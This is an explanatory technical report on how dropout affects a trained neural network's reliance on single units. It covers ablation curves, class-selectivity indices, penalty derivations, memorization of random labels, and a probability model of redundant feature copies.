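# Dropout and reliance on single highly selective neurons in trained classifiers

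## What dropout, ablation and class selectivity are

Dropout is a technique for training artificial neural networks. At every training step it switches off a random share of the network's units, and the remaining units have to produce the answer. Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, where a large network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Since any unit may be missing at any step, one might expect a network trained this way not to rely heavily on any single unit. Researchers test this by ablation, which means disabling units in a trained network and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Related research studies class-selective units, such as a "cat neuron" that responds strongly to pictures of cats and weakly to everything else. Such units are easy to interpret, but that doesn't show that the network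 needs them.

Most of the core experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and use image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The experiments repeatedly use MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs, ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

### Units

A classifier is a stack of layers, each of which takes the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activity. Most of the experiments here use the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activity is never negative, and for many inputs it is zero.

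A convolutional layer instead slides a small filter, typically three by three pixels, across the whole image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter outputs a grid of activities called a feature map, or channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the DeepMind study that started much of this debate, counts an entire feature map as one unit. From here on, a unit likewise means one neuron in a fully connected layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer.

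### Dropout as an algorithm

Dropout has one setting, the dropout rate p, which is the probability of setting a unit to zero at a given training step. The following procedure applies to each training example in each layer that uses dropout.

1. Draw a mask: for each unit j, a random number m_j that is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, independently of the other units.
2. Multiply each unit's activity h_j by its m_j, which silences the units that drew a 0.
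3. Divide the activities of the survivors by 1 − p, so that the next layer receives m_j h_j / (1 − p).
4. Compute the network's output and its error, and work out the weight corrections through the surviving units only. A silenced unit learns nothing from that example.

At test time there is no mask and no rescaling, and all units take part.

Suppose four units have activities 2, 0, 6 and 4, the dropout rate is 0.5, and the mask keeps the first and third. The next layer then receives 4, 0, 12 and 0. The next example gets a new mask. Averaged over all masks, each unit passes on (1 − p) × h_j / (1 − p) = h_j, which is its activity without dropout. The purpose of step 3 is to give the layers above inputs of the same average size in training and in use. The rescaling does not remove the noise, however. The variance of what a unit passes on is h_j² × p / (1 − p), so the standard deviation equals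 the activity at a rate of 0.5 and is a third of it at 0.1.

In the original 2012 paper, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues omitted half the hidden units on each training case without scaling up the rest, and corrected for this by halving the outgoing weights at test time. In *Dropout*, the longer journal treatment, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) note that scaling up the retained units' outputs during training achieves the same effect, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. Standard software now uses this second method, called "inverted dropout", as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. In the 2014 paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so its recommended range of 0.5 to 0.8 for hidden layers corresponds to dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.5.

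In convolutional layers, a unit here means a whole feature map. Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered positions within a map, so it rarely removes the whole unit. Only channel dropout, which removes complete maps, exposes the network to the loss of a unit during training.

### Why its inventors wanted it

Dropout was originally meant to keep units from relying on particular other units. In ordinary training, each weight changes to reduce the error given what all the other units are currently doing, so one unit can end up correcting another's mistakes. Hinton and colleagues called this co-adaptation, where a feature detector is useful only in combination with several specific others. Co-adapted units can fit the training data very well and still fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any unit at any training step, each unit has to be useful alongside a random, constantly changing set of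 others. Srivastava and colleagues compared this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

Their direct evidence for the mechanism was visual. They trained two small networks of 256 hidden units to reproduce images of digits, one with dropout at a rate of 0.5 and one without. The two networks had similar test errors, but individual units appeared to pick out edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout and did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the other. Dropout also improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, where using it in all layers reduced a convolutional network's error from 43.48% to 37.20%.

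The aim of breaking up co-adaptation does not by itself settle whether dropout should produce fewer highly selective units or more of them. A unit that detects cats on its own fully meets this aim, since it is useful whichever other units are present. But that unit may itself be dropped, which is a reason for the layer above not to give it too much weight.

*Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that dropout of individual activations has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language models, which see most of their text once and so have little chance to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that models trained on a single pass through their data did better without dropout. It remains useful where data are scarce or repeated. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*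 (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a small language model was trained for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens, and a dropout rate of 0.1 in its feed-forward layers raised its average score on six benchmarks from 46.83% to 51.30%.

### Ablation

Ablating a unit means fixing its activity at a constant value for every input while the network's weights are held fixed. The effect of ablating a single unit is measured by how much the network's error rises. To study many units at once, Morcos and colleagues disabled a growing fraction q of them in random order and recorded accuracy at each step. They repeated this with ten random orders. The plot of accuracy against q, called the cumulative ablation curve, starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.

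If accuracy stays high until most of the units are clamped, the network has spread its information widely, whereas a drop after only a few shows that it depends on each of them. Morcos and colleagues call this dependence reliance on single directions, where a single direction is the activity of one unit or of one fixed weighted combination of units. Clamping tests only reliance on individual units. To test reliance on combinations, they added random noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's variability, and gradually increased it.

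Units are removed in random order, so the curve shows the average effect and can understate the damage from removing specific units. A network might fail completely without one particular unit but barely change when it loses any other. With a tenth of the units removed, that unit is missing in only one order out of ten, so the average curve slopes down gently even though ablating that unit alone would make the network fail. Testing whether a network relies on a few particular units therefore requires ablating those units, as well as measuring the curve.

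The choice of constant also matters. Clamping a unit to any constant makes its activity independent of the input, but if the unit rarely takes that value, some of the damage will come from giving the layers above an unusual input rather than from the missing information. Morcos and colleagues compared clamping to zero with clamping to the unit's average activity in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that clamping to the average did more damage. They therefore used zero throughout, which also matches the usual practice in pruning, where engineers delete units to make a network smaller. They did not explain the difference, but a plausible explanation is that rectified units output zero for many inputs and may seldom be near their average, so zero is a more usual input for the layers above.

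Zero is also the value that dropout imposes, which makes ablation look like the same operation carried out later. There are important differences:

| | Dropout | Cumulative ablation |
|---|---|---|
| When | During training | After training |
| Weights | Adapt to the missing units | Fixed |
| Which units are missing | A new random set for each example | The same set for every example |
| Share removed | Around p at every step | From none to all |
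| Survivors | Rescaled by 1/(1 − p) | Left as they are |

The second row matters most, because a network can adjust to dropout as it learns, but an ablated network isn't trained further after its units are removed. The last row is easier to overlook. Setting 30% of a layer's units to zero without rescaling the others reduces the average input to the next layer by about 30%, a shift that a network trained with the rescaled form of dropout has not encountered. Some studies randomly remove units from a trained network to test its robustness. This report calls that evaluation dropout, although it is closer to ablation than to training with dropout.

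### Class selectivity

Ablation measures what the network loses without a unit. Class selectivity describes what the unit responds to. Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure from neuroscience. For each class, they computed a unit's average activity over the test images of that class, first averaging over all positions if the unit was a feature map. Then they compared the highest of these class averages, μ_max, with the mean over all the other classes, μ_rest:

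selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 when the unit is equally active for every class and 1 when it is active for only one class. A unit that averages 8 for one class and 2 for the rest scores (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. The index does not depend on the overall level of activity, so a unit that averages 0.08 and 0.02 also scores 0.6, although it may have far less influence on the layer above.

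Another unit might average 4 for cats, 4 for dogs and 0 for each of eight other classes. The mean over the nine classes other than cats is 4/9, or about 0.44, so the index is (4 − 0.44) / (4 + 0.44) = 0.8. This unit responds equally to two classes, yet it scores higher than the earlier unit, which clearly responds most strongly to one class. The effect grows with the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, the same cat-and-dog unit would score 0.998, and a unit equally active for ten classes and silent for the rest would score about 0.98. A high index therefore shows that a unit is silent or nearly silent for most classes, but it doesn't show that the unit represents a single class.

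A unit's average activity can be much higher for cats than for any other class even if the unit barely responds to many individual cats or responds strongly to a few trucks. Some researchers therefore prefer a stricter standard, the local code, which requires a unit's activity to separate every example of one class from every example of all the others. The index can also understate how informative a unit is, since a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about an image's class and so gives credit for information about many classes.

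### Memorization and mixed units

Researchers can study overfitting in isolation by randomly shuffling some or all of a data set's labels among its images, so that each label is as common as before but unrelated to the picture. A large enough network can still reach nearly perfect accuracy on the shuffled labels, but only by memorizing them, because there is no pattern to learn. Comparing it with a network trained on the true labels shows how memorization changes reliance on single units. A network that has memorized random labels cannot predict new ones, so Morcos and colleagues used accuracy on the training data for the cumulative ablation curves in these comparisons. Those curves show how robustly a network keeps its fit to the training data, which is related to accuracy on new images but not the same thing.

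The other complication is that many units have no simple description. Morcos and Barrett (2018) contrasted the cat neuron with a "confusing" neuron in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a plain-language account of the DeepMind work. The confusing neuron's responses to burgers, giraffes, houses and planes follow no apparent rule. Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature then corresponds to a combination of units, and because these combinations overlap, the presence of one feature slightly disturbs the reading of others, an effect called interference. The selectivity index cannot identify polysemantic units. For example, it cannot show whether the cat-and-dog unit above is polysemantic or responds to fur, which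 both animals have.

Reliance and selectivity are separate properties, since a network may depend on a few units that have no clear preference for any class and may contain many strongly selective units that it could do without. Dropout does not act directly on either property, and Morcos and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it discourages reliance on single directions only up to about the dropout rate used in training. This leaves open whether dropout stops a network from relying on a few selective units.

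## How dropout pushes a network to spread information over many units

Dropout indirectly pushes a network to share information among units, because its random masks add noise to the network's output. An output that depends on a single unit changes completely when that unit is dropped, while an output built from many small contributions varies much less from mask to mask. For a linear output with squared error, a short derivation gives the exact size of this pressure.

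### The penalty for a linear output

Suppose a layer of units with activities h_j feeds one output through weights w_j. The output is the sum of the contributions c_j = w_j h_j, and the loss on an example with target y is (y − Σ c_j)². During training, dropout replaces each contribution with m_j c_j / (1 − p), where m_j is the unit's entry in the random mask.

1. The rescaling keeps the average output over all masks at Σ c_j.
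2. The variance of each contribution is c_j² × p / (1 − p). The masks of different units are independent, so these variances add up, and the variance of the output is p / (1 − p) × Σ c_j².
3. The average squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed target equals the squared distance from its mean to the target, plus its variance.

Together these steps give

average dropout loss = (y − Σ w_j h_j)² + p / (1 − p) × Σ (w_j h_j)²

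The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty, or regularizer, which gives some solutions a higher total loss than others even if they fit the data equally well. Its strength, p / (1 − p), is 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 0.25 at a rate of 0.2.

Weight decay, the most common regularizer, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights. The dropout penalty squares the product of each weight and its unit's activity, so a large weight adds nothing to the penalty on examples where the unit is silent. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes the linear case as weight decay applied after rescaling every input feature to a common size.

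Zhang and Xu (2022) proved in *Implicit regularization of dropout* that the formula also holds for a deep network with squared error if only the last hidden layer uses dropout. They tested it by training networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, either with dropout or with the penalty added to the loss instead. At each dropout rate, the two methods reached similar test accuracy, above 88%, compared with 79% for networks trained with neither.

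### What another copy is worth

Now let k identical units share one contribution c equally, so that each supplies c/k. The output is the same as before, but the sum of squares falls from c² to k × (c/k)² = c²/k. Dividing a contribution among k units therefore divides its penalty by k. For a contribution of 1, the penalties are:

| Units sharing the contribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
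| Penalty at p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Penalty at p = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

The first two entries are easy to check by hand. With a target of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5, a single unit outputs either 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1. Two units together output 0 a quarter of the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 1 half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5.

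Going from k units to k + 1 reduces the penalty by p/(1 − p) × [1/k − 1/(k + 1)], which equals p/(1 − p) × 1/(k(k + 1)). At a dropout rate of p = 0.5, the second unit reduces it by 0.5, the third by 0.17 and the eleventh by 0.009. The benefit shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so in this model another copy always helps if a spare unit is available.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a general version of this result for linear networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs. They measured a unit's influence as the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. The dropout penalty is then p / (1 − p) times the sum of squared influences. At every global optimum, all r hidden units have equal influence, and the penalty equals p / (1 − p) times the squared total influence, divided by r. In simulations with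 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences in influence disappeared during training, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

Units can have equal influence without duplicating each other. If a task involves four independent signals of equal strength and the layer has four units, giving each unit its own signal satisfies the condition, but no signal has a backup. The penalty produces copies when there are more units than signals.

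### Partners and copies

Dropout may change a network in two different ways, though discussions often treat them as one. It may discourage a unit from depending on particular other units, and it may encourage several units to carry the same information. The penalty for a linear output supports both effects.

Suppose one unit contributes 3 and another contributes −2, for a total of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty is 9 + 4 = 13. The units are co-adapted because the second corrects the first. Replacing them with a single unit that contributes 1 removes the co-adaptation and reduces the penalty to 1, but the output then depends entirely on that unit. Splitting the contribution equally between two units creates redundancy, but reduces the penalty by only another 0.5. Hinton and colleagues had both reduced co-adaptation and redundancy in mind in 2012, when they compared dropout to a theory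 of sex in evolution. According to that theory, organisms are more robust if they can perform a function in several alternative ways, each using only a few co-adapted genes.

The penalty depends on how much each unit contributes, not directly on what it detects. If a unit that detects ears and a unit that detects whiskers each supply half of the evidence on a picture of a cat, the penalty is the same as for two whisker detectors that each supply half. But on pictures where the ears are hidden, the whisker unit has to supply all the evidence, and the penalty doubles. Two units that always respond in proportion to each other avoid this increase.

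Zhang and Xu showed this with two rectified units fitted to two data points. Many pairs of units fit both points exactly, but the penalty is lowest when each unit's output is proportional to the target on both points, so the two units have the same orientation. They call this grouping condensation. Their proof covers two-layer rectified networks with a single input, but they also found condensation in experiments on larger networks, including ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The noise from training on small batches did not produce condensation in a similar test.

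### What changes in a classifier

Classifiers usually minimize a logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct class. Wager and colleagues analysed the two-class version with a single layer, where dropout removes input features. The same mathematics applies to a network's last layer if its units' activities stand in for the features. Writing π for the predicted probability of one class, the penalty on an example is approximately

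½ × p / (1 − p) × π(1 − π) × Σ (w_j h_j)²

The new factor, π(1 − π), is 0.25 when the predicted probability π is 0.5 and about 0.01 when π is 0.01 or 0.99. The penalty therefore favours confident predictions as well as small contributions. It does not depend on the correct labels.

This form of the penalty penalizes rare but informative features only lightly. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 useful features, each active in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. After training on 75 examples, dropout at a rate of 0.9 reached 73% accuracy on test examples that contained a useful feature, compared with 66% for weight decay. A unit that responds to only one class out of many is also a rare feature in this sense, so the penalty does not generally push the network to eliminate it. A footnote in the paper adds that a rare feature benefits only if it works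 together with other features to produce confident predictions, so dropout favors units that agree with one another.

The approximation fails when weights are large. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) worked with the exact penalty and found that when a single weight grows and the others are zero, the penalty never exceeds p × ln 2, where p is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.5, this limit is about 0.35. The penalty is bounded because when the mask removes the only useful unit, the classifier gives each class a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.69, however large the weight is.

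The same reasoning shows how much copies help a confident classifier. If k units agree and all have large weights, the classifier has to guess only when the mask removes all of them, which happens with probability p^k. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty approaches 0.35, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04 for one to four units. Each extra copy halves the remaining penalty, so the benefit of spreading information over more units shrinks faster than with squared error.

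Helmbold and Long proved that if two features push in opposite directions on some example, dropout's exact logistic penalty grows without limit as their weights grow together. If the features always push in the same direction, the penalty stays bounded, and increasing the smaller weight can even reduce it. The penalty therefore strongly discourages units from cancelling each other and more weakly encourages spreading weight across units that agree.

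However, dropout can increase reliance on one strong unit if the alternative is a large group of weak units that often disagree. Helmbold and Long constructed a task in which one feature is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of all the others is always right, but only by a single vote. With an even number of features above 125 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the best solution under dropout gives the one good feature too much weight and so makes errors on at least 10% of examples. With sufficiently weak weight decay instead of dropout, the best solution makes no errors.

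### What changes in a deep network

When lower layers also use dropout, the noise passes through further units before it reaches the output. Rectified units cut off negative totals, so the average output over masks generally differs from the output of the intact network, and the first step of the derivation fails. Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, studied rectified networks with squared error and dropout on the inputs and all hidden layers. They defined the penalty as the average loss under dropout minus the loss of the intact network, and found several differences from weight decay:

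- The penalty can be negative. In their example, two inputs of 1 and −1 feed two hidden units, all weights are 1 and the target is 8. The inputs cancel, so the intact network outputs 0 and has a loss of 64. At a rate of 0.5 the mask sometimes removes only the negative input, and the average loss falls to 54.
- The penalty can depend on the correct labels, and a higher dropout rate does not always increase it.
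- Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by the same constant leaves the dropout loss unchanged, provided the biases change to match. Rescaling the inputs does not change how well the best solutions under dropout fit the data. Weight decay is sensitive to both.
- The penalty can grow exponentially with the number of layers while the weight-decay penalty grows roughly linearly. Their proof uses networks with small weights whose outputs grow exponentially with depth.

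Their most relevant result concerns co-adaptation. They considered a task with two examples, in which the target is 0 if all inputs are 0 and 1 if all inputs are 1. A network can solve this task with positive weights alone. Yet they proved that in a sufficiently wide network with either two inputs or more than 18, every optimal solution under dropout includes negative weights.

The negative weights compensate for missing inputs. In the arrangement that Helmbold and Long used in their proof, the first hidden unit responds if the first input is present. The second responds if the first input is missing and the second is present, and so on. Exactly one unit in the block responds as long as any input is present, so the total stays constant. The inputs are redundant only because the weights are carefully coordinated, which Helmbold and Long describe as arguably a form of co-adaptation. Unlike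 in the linear case, redundancy here does not come with independence from partners.

They also trained small networks with six inputs from ten random starting points. Of the 840 weights in total, 76 were negative at the start, none below −0.1. After training with dropout, 82 were negative, 70 of them below −0.1. Weight decay left only seven negative weights, all very close to zero.

### Noise, specialization and recent theory

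The penalty does not account for all of dropout's effect. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) describes an experiment with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in which each update averaged over several dropout masks. Averaging makes the updates less random without changing the expected loss or the penalty. Performance got worse, which suggests that the randomness itself helps. In Zhang and Xu's small image experiments, by contrast, the penalty alone reproduced almost all of the gain in accuracy.

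Researchers still treat dropout as a penalty. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) replaces random masks with fixed penalty terms in Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and sets separate strengths for different parts of the network. In deep networks, dropout also has a drawback that the one-layer calculation leaves out. According to *Dropout Universality* (2026), it shortens the distance information travels through the layers, which is a reason to concentrate dropout near the input.

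*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives exact equations for a very high-dimensional two-layer network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from noisy labels. In one case, two hidden units learn to match a single teacher unit. Each unit's weights have a part that matches the teacher and a part that is noise. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and pick up similar noise, which adds up in the output. At a dropout rate of 0.32, they often train separately, so their noise is less similar and partly cancels. Each unit matches the teacher less closely than without dropout, but together they make smaller errors. This supports the idea that dropout spreads useful information over several units, though good copies share the signal and differ in their noise.

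Dropout can also spread information too widely. When the network has as many hidden units as its teacher, each unit normally specializes in one teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco showed that above a critical dropout rate, the units never specialize and each remains equally aligned with all the teacher's units. In a related case with two hidden units and one teacher unit, little or no dropout worked best when the labels were nearly clean. With very noisy labels, a rate of 0.3 worked better than 0.04, even though it prevented specialization. Their equations assume a new example at every training step, so they do not cover networks that memorize a fixed training set.

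## Why the protection stops near the training dropout rate

Dropout makes it worthwhile for a network to copy the same information into several units, but each further copy helps less than the last. Morcos and colleagues argued in 2018 that a network makes only as many copies as it needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. If so, a network that has memorized its data would still rely on single directions once a larger share of its units is removed than during training. Their argument starts from the finding that, among networks trained without dropout, those that memorize depend more heavily on individual units.

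### Memorization and reliance on few units

In ordinary data, one learned pattern, such as the horizontal bar of a 7, helps with thousands of images. With random labels, the network has to store something about each image separately. Morcos and colleagues expected this to use more of the network's capacity, and therefore more directions, making a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter. This assumes that memorizing uses a sizeable part of the capacity. A very large network that has memorized a handful of labels could lose most of its units without losing accuracy.

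The experiments used three kinds of network: a fully connected one with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, for ImageNet. Some networks were trained on true labels and others on data sets with varying shares of corrupted labels. The ablations covered all hidden layers in the MNIST networks, but only the feature maps of the last three layers in the other two kinds. In all three, the networks trained on corrupted labels lost training accuracy sooner as units were ablated, although a larger share of corrupted labels did not always mean a faster loss. Adding noise to all units at once gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the weakness also extends to combinations of units.

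Corrupted labels force a network to memorize, so the link might not hold for normal training. To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 identically designed networks on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, networks with a smaller area under the cumulative ablation curve tended to have a larger generalization error. But the networks fell into separate clusters, and reliance jumped from one cluster to another. The team suspected this might reflect the particular solutions the training procedure tends to find, but it also saw the correlation within clusters.

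The same relationship appeared during the training of a single MNIST network, where the area under the curve began to shrink at about the point where training and test loss diverged. This fits an earlier result from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), in which Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on data with 20% to 80% random labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted much of the training set, so they learned general patterns first and memorized the random labels later. Reliance on single directions apparently grows in this later phase. In a sweep of 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of training settings, Morcos and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area under the curve and test accuracy.

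Later work has confirmed the link for individual examples. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the images a wrong label. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean examples, they found the unit that mattered most to the prediction, set it to zero, and repeated this until the prediction changed. The search also tried to preserve performance on other training images, to avoid units that the whole network needs. On average, changing the prediction took setting 5.1 units to zero for mislabelled examples and 15.7 for clean ones. The critical units were spread over many layers, and those for mislabelled examples mattered less to the rest of the training set.

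This is a harsher test than random ablation because it targets the units that matter most for one image. It also reveals a difference that isn't visible in the average curves. A memorized label can depend on about five units in the whole network, while an ordinary image's label depends on roughly three times as many.

Two studies extend the finding to correctly labelled but unusual data. Both examine minority groups, which are sets of examples that are rare in the training data, often because they break a correlation that most examples follow. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that predictions flip after the loss of considerably fewer units for minority examples than for majority examples. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), altering a handful of selected units sharply changed accuracy on minority groups, whether the researchers deleted the units,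 reset their weights at random or added noise. A network trained on true labels can therefore be robust on average and still depend on very few units for its rarest cases.

### The copying argument

At first sight, dropout should cure this fragility. Morcos and colleagues gave a reason why the cure would be incomplete, which breaks down into three steps:

1. A memorizing network with enough spare units can survive dropout by copying. If the information in one direction also exists in several others, a mask does harm only when it removes all of them at once.
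2. Training encourages only the minimum number of copies that protects against the dropout rate in use.
3. Past that rate, the removals start to eliminate every copy of some pieces of information, and the network is again highly reliant on the directions that remain.

The first step is about what a network can do, and the penalty calculation for a linear output supports it. The second step is a stronger claim about where training stops. This second step explains why the protection ends near the dropout rate, because a network with many more copies than it needed would remain robust well beyond that rate.

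The argument is about memorized information. A network trained on true labels may have other sources of redundancy, so it will not necessarily fail at the same point.

### The 2018 experiment

To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 2,048 units per hidden layer and dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At each rate, some networks learned the true labels and others learned fully corrupted ones. They trained these networks for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 640 for their other MNIST networks. They then removed units cumulatively and measured accuracy on the training data.

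Both kinds of network lost very little accuracy while the share of removed units stayed below the training dropout rate. Soon after that point, the networks trained on corrupted labels began to lose accuracy, much faster than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were similarly robust at all three dropout rates.

Robustness below the training dropout rate is expected. Dropout training directly minimizes the error with about that share of units missing, so any network that fits its data well under dropout should be robust in this range, with or without copies. The stronger evidence for the argument is that the performance of the corrupted-label networks fell early, and that the fall began later in networks trained at higher dropout rates.

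For networks trained on true labels, the curves were similar at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that most of their robustness comes from the structure of the data or from other aspects of training. If dropout were the main source, training at 0.3 should have protected them for longer than training at 0.1. The experiment can't settle this, because all its networks used some dropout. The networks in the earlier MNIST comparison used none, but they were narrower, at 512 units per layer, and trained for about an eighth as long.

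### Dropout slows memorization

Dropout also affects how much a network memorizes. In the 2018 experiment, networks trained on corrupted labels needed more epochs at higher dropout rates and ended with a poorer fit. Arpit and colleagues found a similar effect a year earlier with small convolutional networks. They trained one set on CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with random labels, using several regularizers at many strengths, including dropout at rates from 0 to 0.9, weight decay, and noise added to the inputs or hidden units. For each setting, they compared the fit to the random labels with accuracy on real validation data.

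Dropout was the most effective single method for reducing the fit to random labels while leaving accuracy on real data nearly unchanged. Combining it with adversarial training, which also trains the network on images slightly altered to fool it, worked even better. Arpit and colleagues described dropout as controlling the speed of memorization.

Networks with enough training time and capacity can often memorize despite dropout. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a fully connected network on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 could fit random labels with a dropout rate of 0.5 in all their fully connected layers. Maini and colleagues found that a network trained with ordinary dropout set to 0.4 still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels in its training set, though their description leaves unclear whether 0.4 is the share of units dropped or kept.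 The 5,000 epochs of training in the 2018 experiment were therefore part of its design, since the copying argument applies only to networks that have memorized despite dropout.

Maini and colleagues also tested "example-tied" dropout, a variant that clarifies the role of random masks. A fixed share of units is always active, and each training example has a small additional set that is active only for that example. Because the same units are active every time a given image appears, the network does not have to store that image's label anywhere else. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted 99.3% of the wrong labels during training. When the researchers switched off all the example-specific units after training, that share fell to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Ordinary dropout does not separate memorization this cleanly, because no unit is reliably active for any example.

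### A simple model of copying

The following calculation illustrates the argument but does not describe any trained network. Suppose each feature has k identical copies in different units, and any one copy is enough. Each unit is missing independently with probability q. A feature is lost only if all its copies are missing, which has probability q^k. If a decision needs ten different features, it survives with probability (1 − q^k)^10.

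| Copies of each feature | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.26 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

With three copies, the decision is nearly safe when 20% of the units are missing, fails about three-quarters of the time when 50% are missing, and almost never survives when 80% are missing. Without copies, it would be unreliable even with 10% missing.

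If training in the model stops adding copies once the decision survives at least 95% of masks, it needs three copies at a dropout rate of 0.1, four at 0.2 and five at 0.3. If units are then removed from the trained network, the chance of survival falls to one half at q = 0.41, 0.51 and 0.58 respectively. As in the experiment, a higher training rate delays the failure. But the decline is gradual, and the halfway point is well above the training rate.

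The more features a decision needs, the closer to the training rate it fails. With 100 features instead of ten, the same 95% standard requires four, five and seven copies of each, and survival drops to one half at dropout rates of 0.29, 0.37 and 0.49. A memorized label that depends on many separate details would therefore fail closer to the training rate than one that depends on a few.

Networks trained on true labels could tolerate the loss of more units without having more copies of each feature. A picture of a 7 usually contains several clues that point to the same answer, so the network may not need all of them. If we change the model so that any six of the ten features are enough, three copies of each give a survival probability above 0.99 when half the units are missing, compared with 0.26 when the decision needs all ten. At q = 0.8, the probability is 0.35 instead of less than 0.001.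 This extra robustness comes from the data, and dropout need not have contributed to it.

### Why training rarely shows heavier losses

In a wide layer, a random dropout mask almost never removes far more units than average, so training does little to prepare the network for heavier losses. With n units and a dropout rate of p, the number of dropped units has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For 2,048 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, the mean is about 410 units and the standard deviation is about 18. The share removed therefore averages 20%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, and fewer than one mask in a thousand removes more than 23%.

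A mask that removed more than 30% of this layer would be over 11 standard deviations from the mean. Even 5,000 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images, with a new mask for every image each time, would produce only 300 million masks, far too few to expect even one that removed so much. The network is never trained with a third of this layer missing, so nothing in its training directly discourages it from failing there.

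In a narrower layer, the fraction of units dropped varies more from mask to mask. With 128 units and the same dropout rate, a mask drops about 26 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 units, or 3.5 percentage points. About one mask in 300 removes more than 30% of the layer. All else being equal, protection in a narrow layer should therefore end slightly less abruptly, though the layer also has less room for copies.

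These figures count missing units, but a feature is lost only when all its copies are dropped. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a feature with three copies disappears completely in 0.8% of masks, whatever the width of the layer. The network can learn from these losses during training, but in a wide layer it does not lose a large share of its features at the same time. If the layer holds 500 features with three copies each, a typical training mask eliminates about four of them, while removing half the units eliminates about 62. A network that has learned to compensate for four missing features may be unable to compensate for 62.

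### Whether the copies exist

Morcos and colleagues inferred the copies from the shape of the ablation curves and did not look for them in the networks. Other studies have measured redundancy more directly, mostly with true labels. Zhang and Xu found condensation in ResNet-18 by counting distinct units, treating two as near duplicates if the cosine similarity of their incoming weights was above 0.95. With dropout, a smaller share of the units was distinct. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It reports that small networks trained with dropout represented fewer distinct features, and attributes this to redundant encoding.

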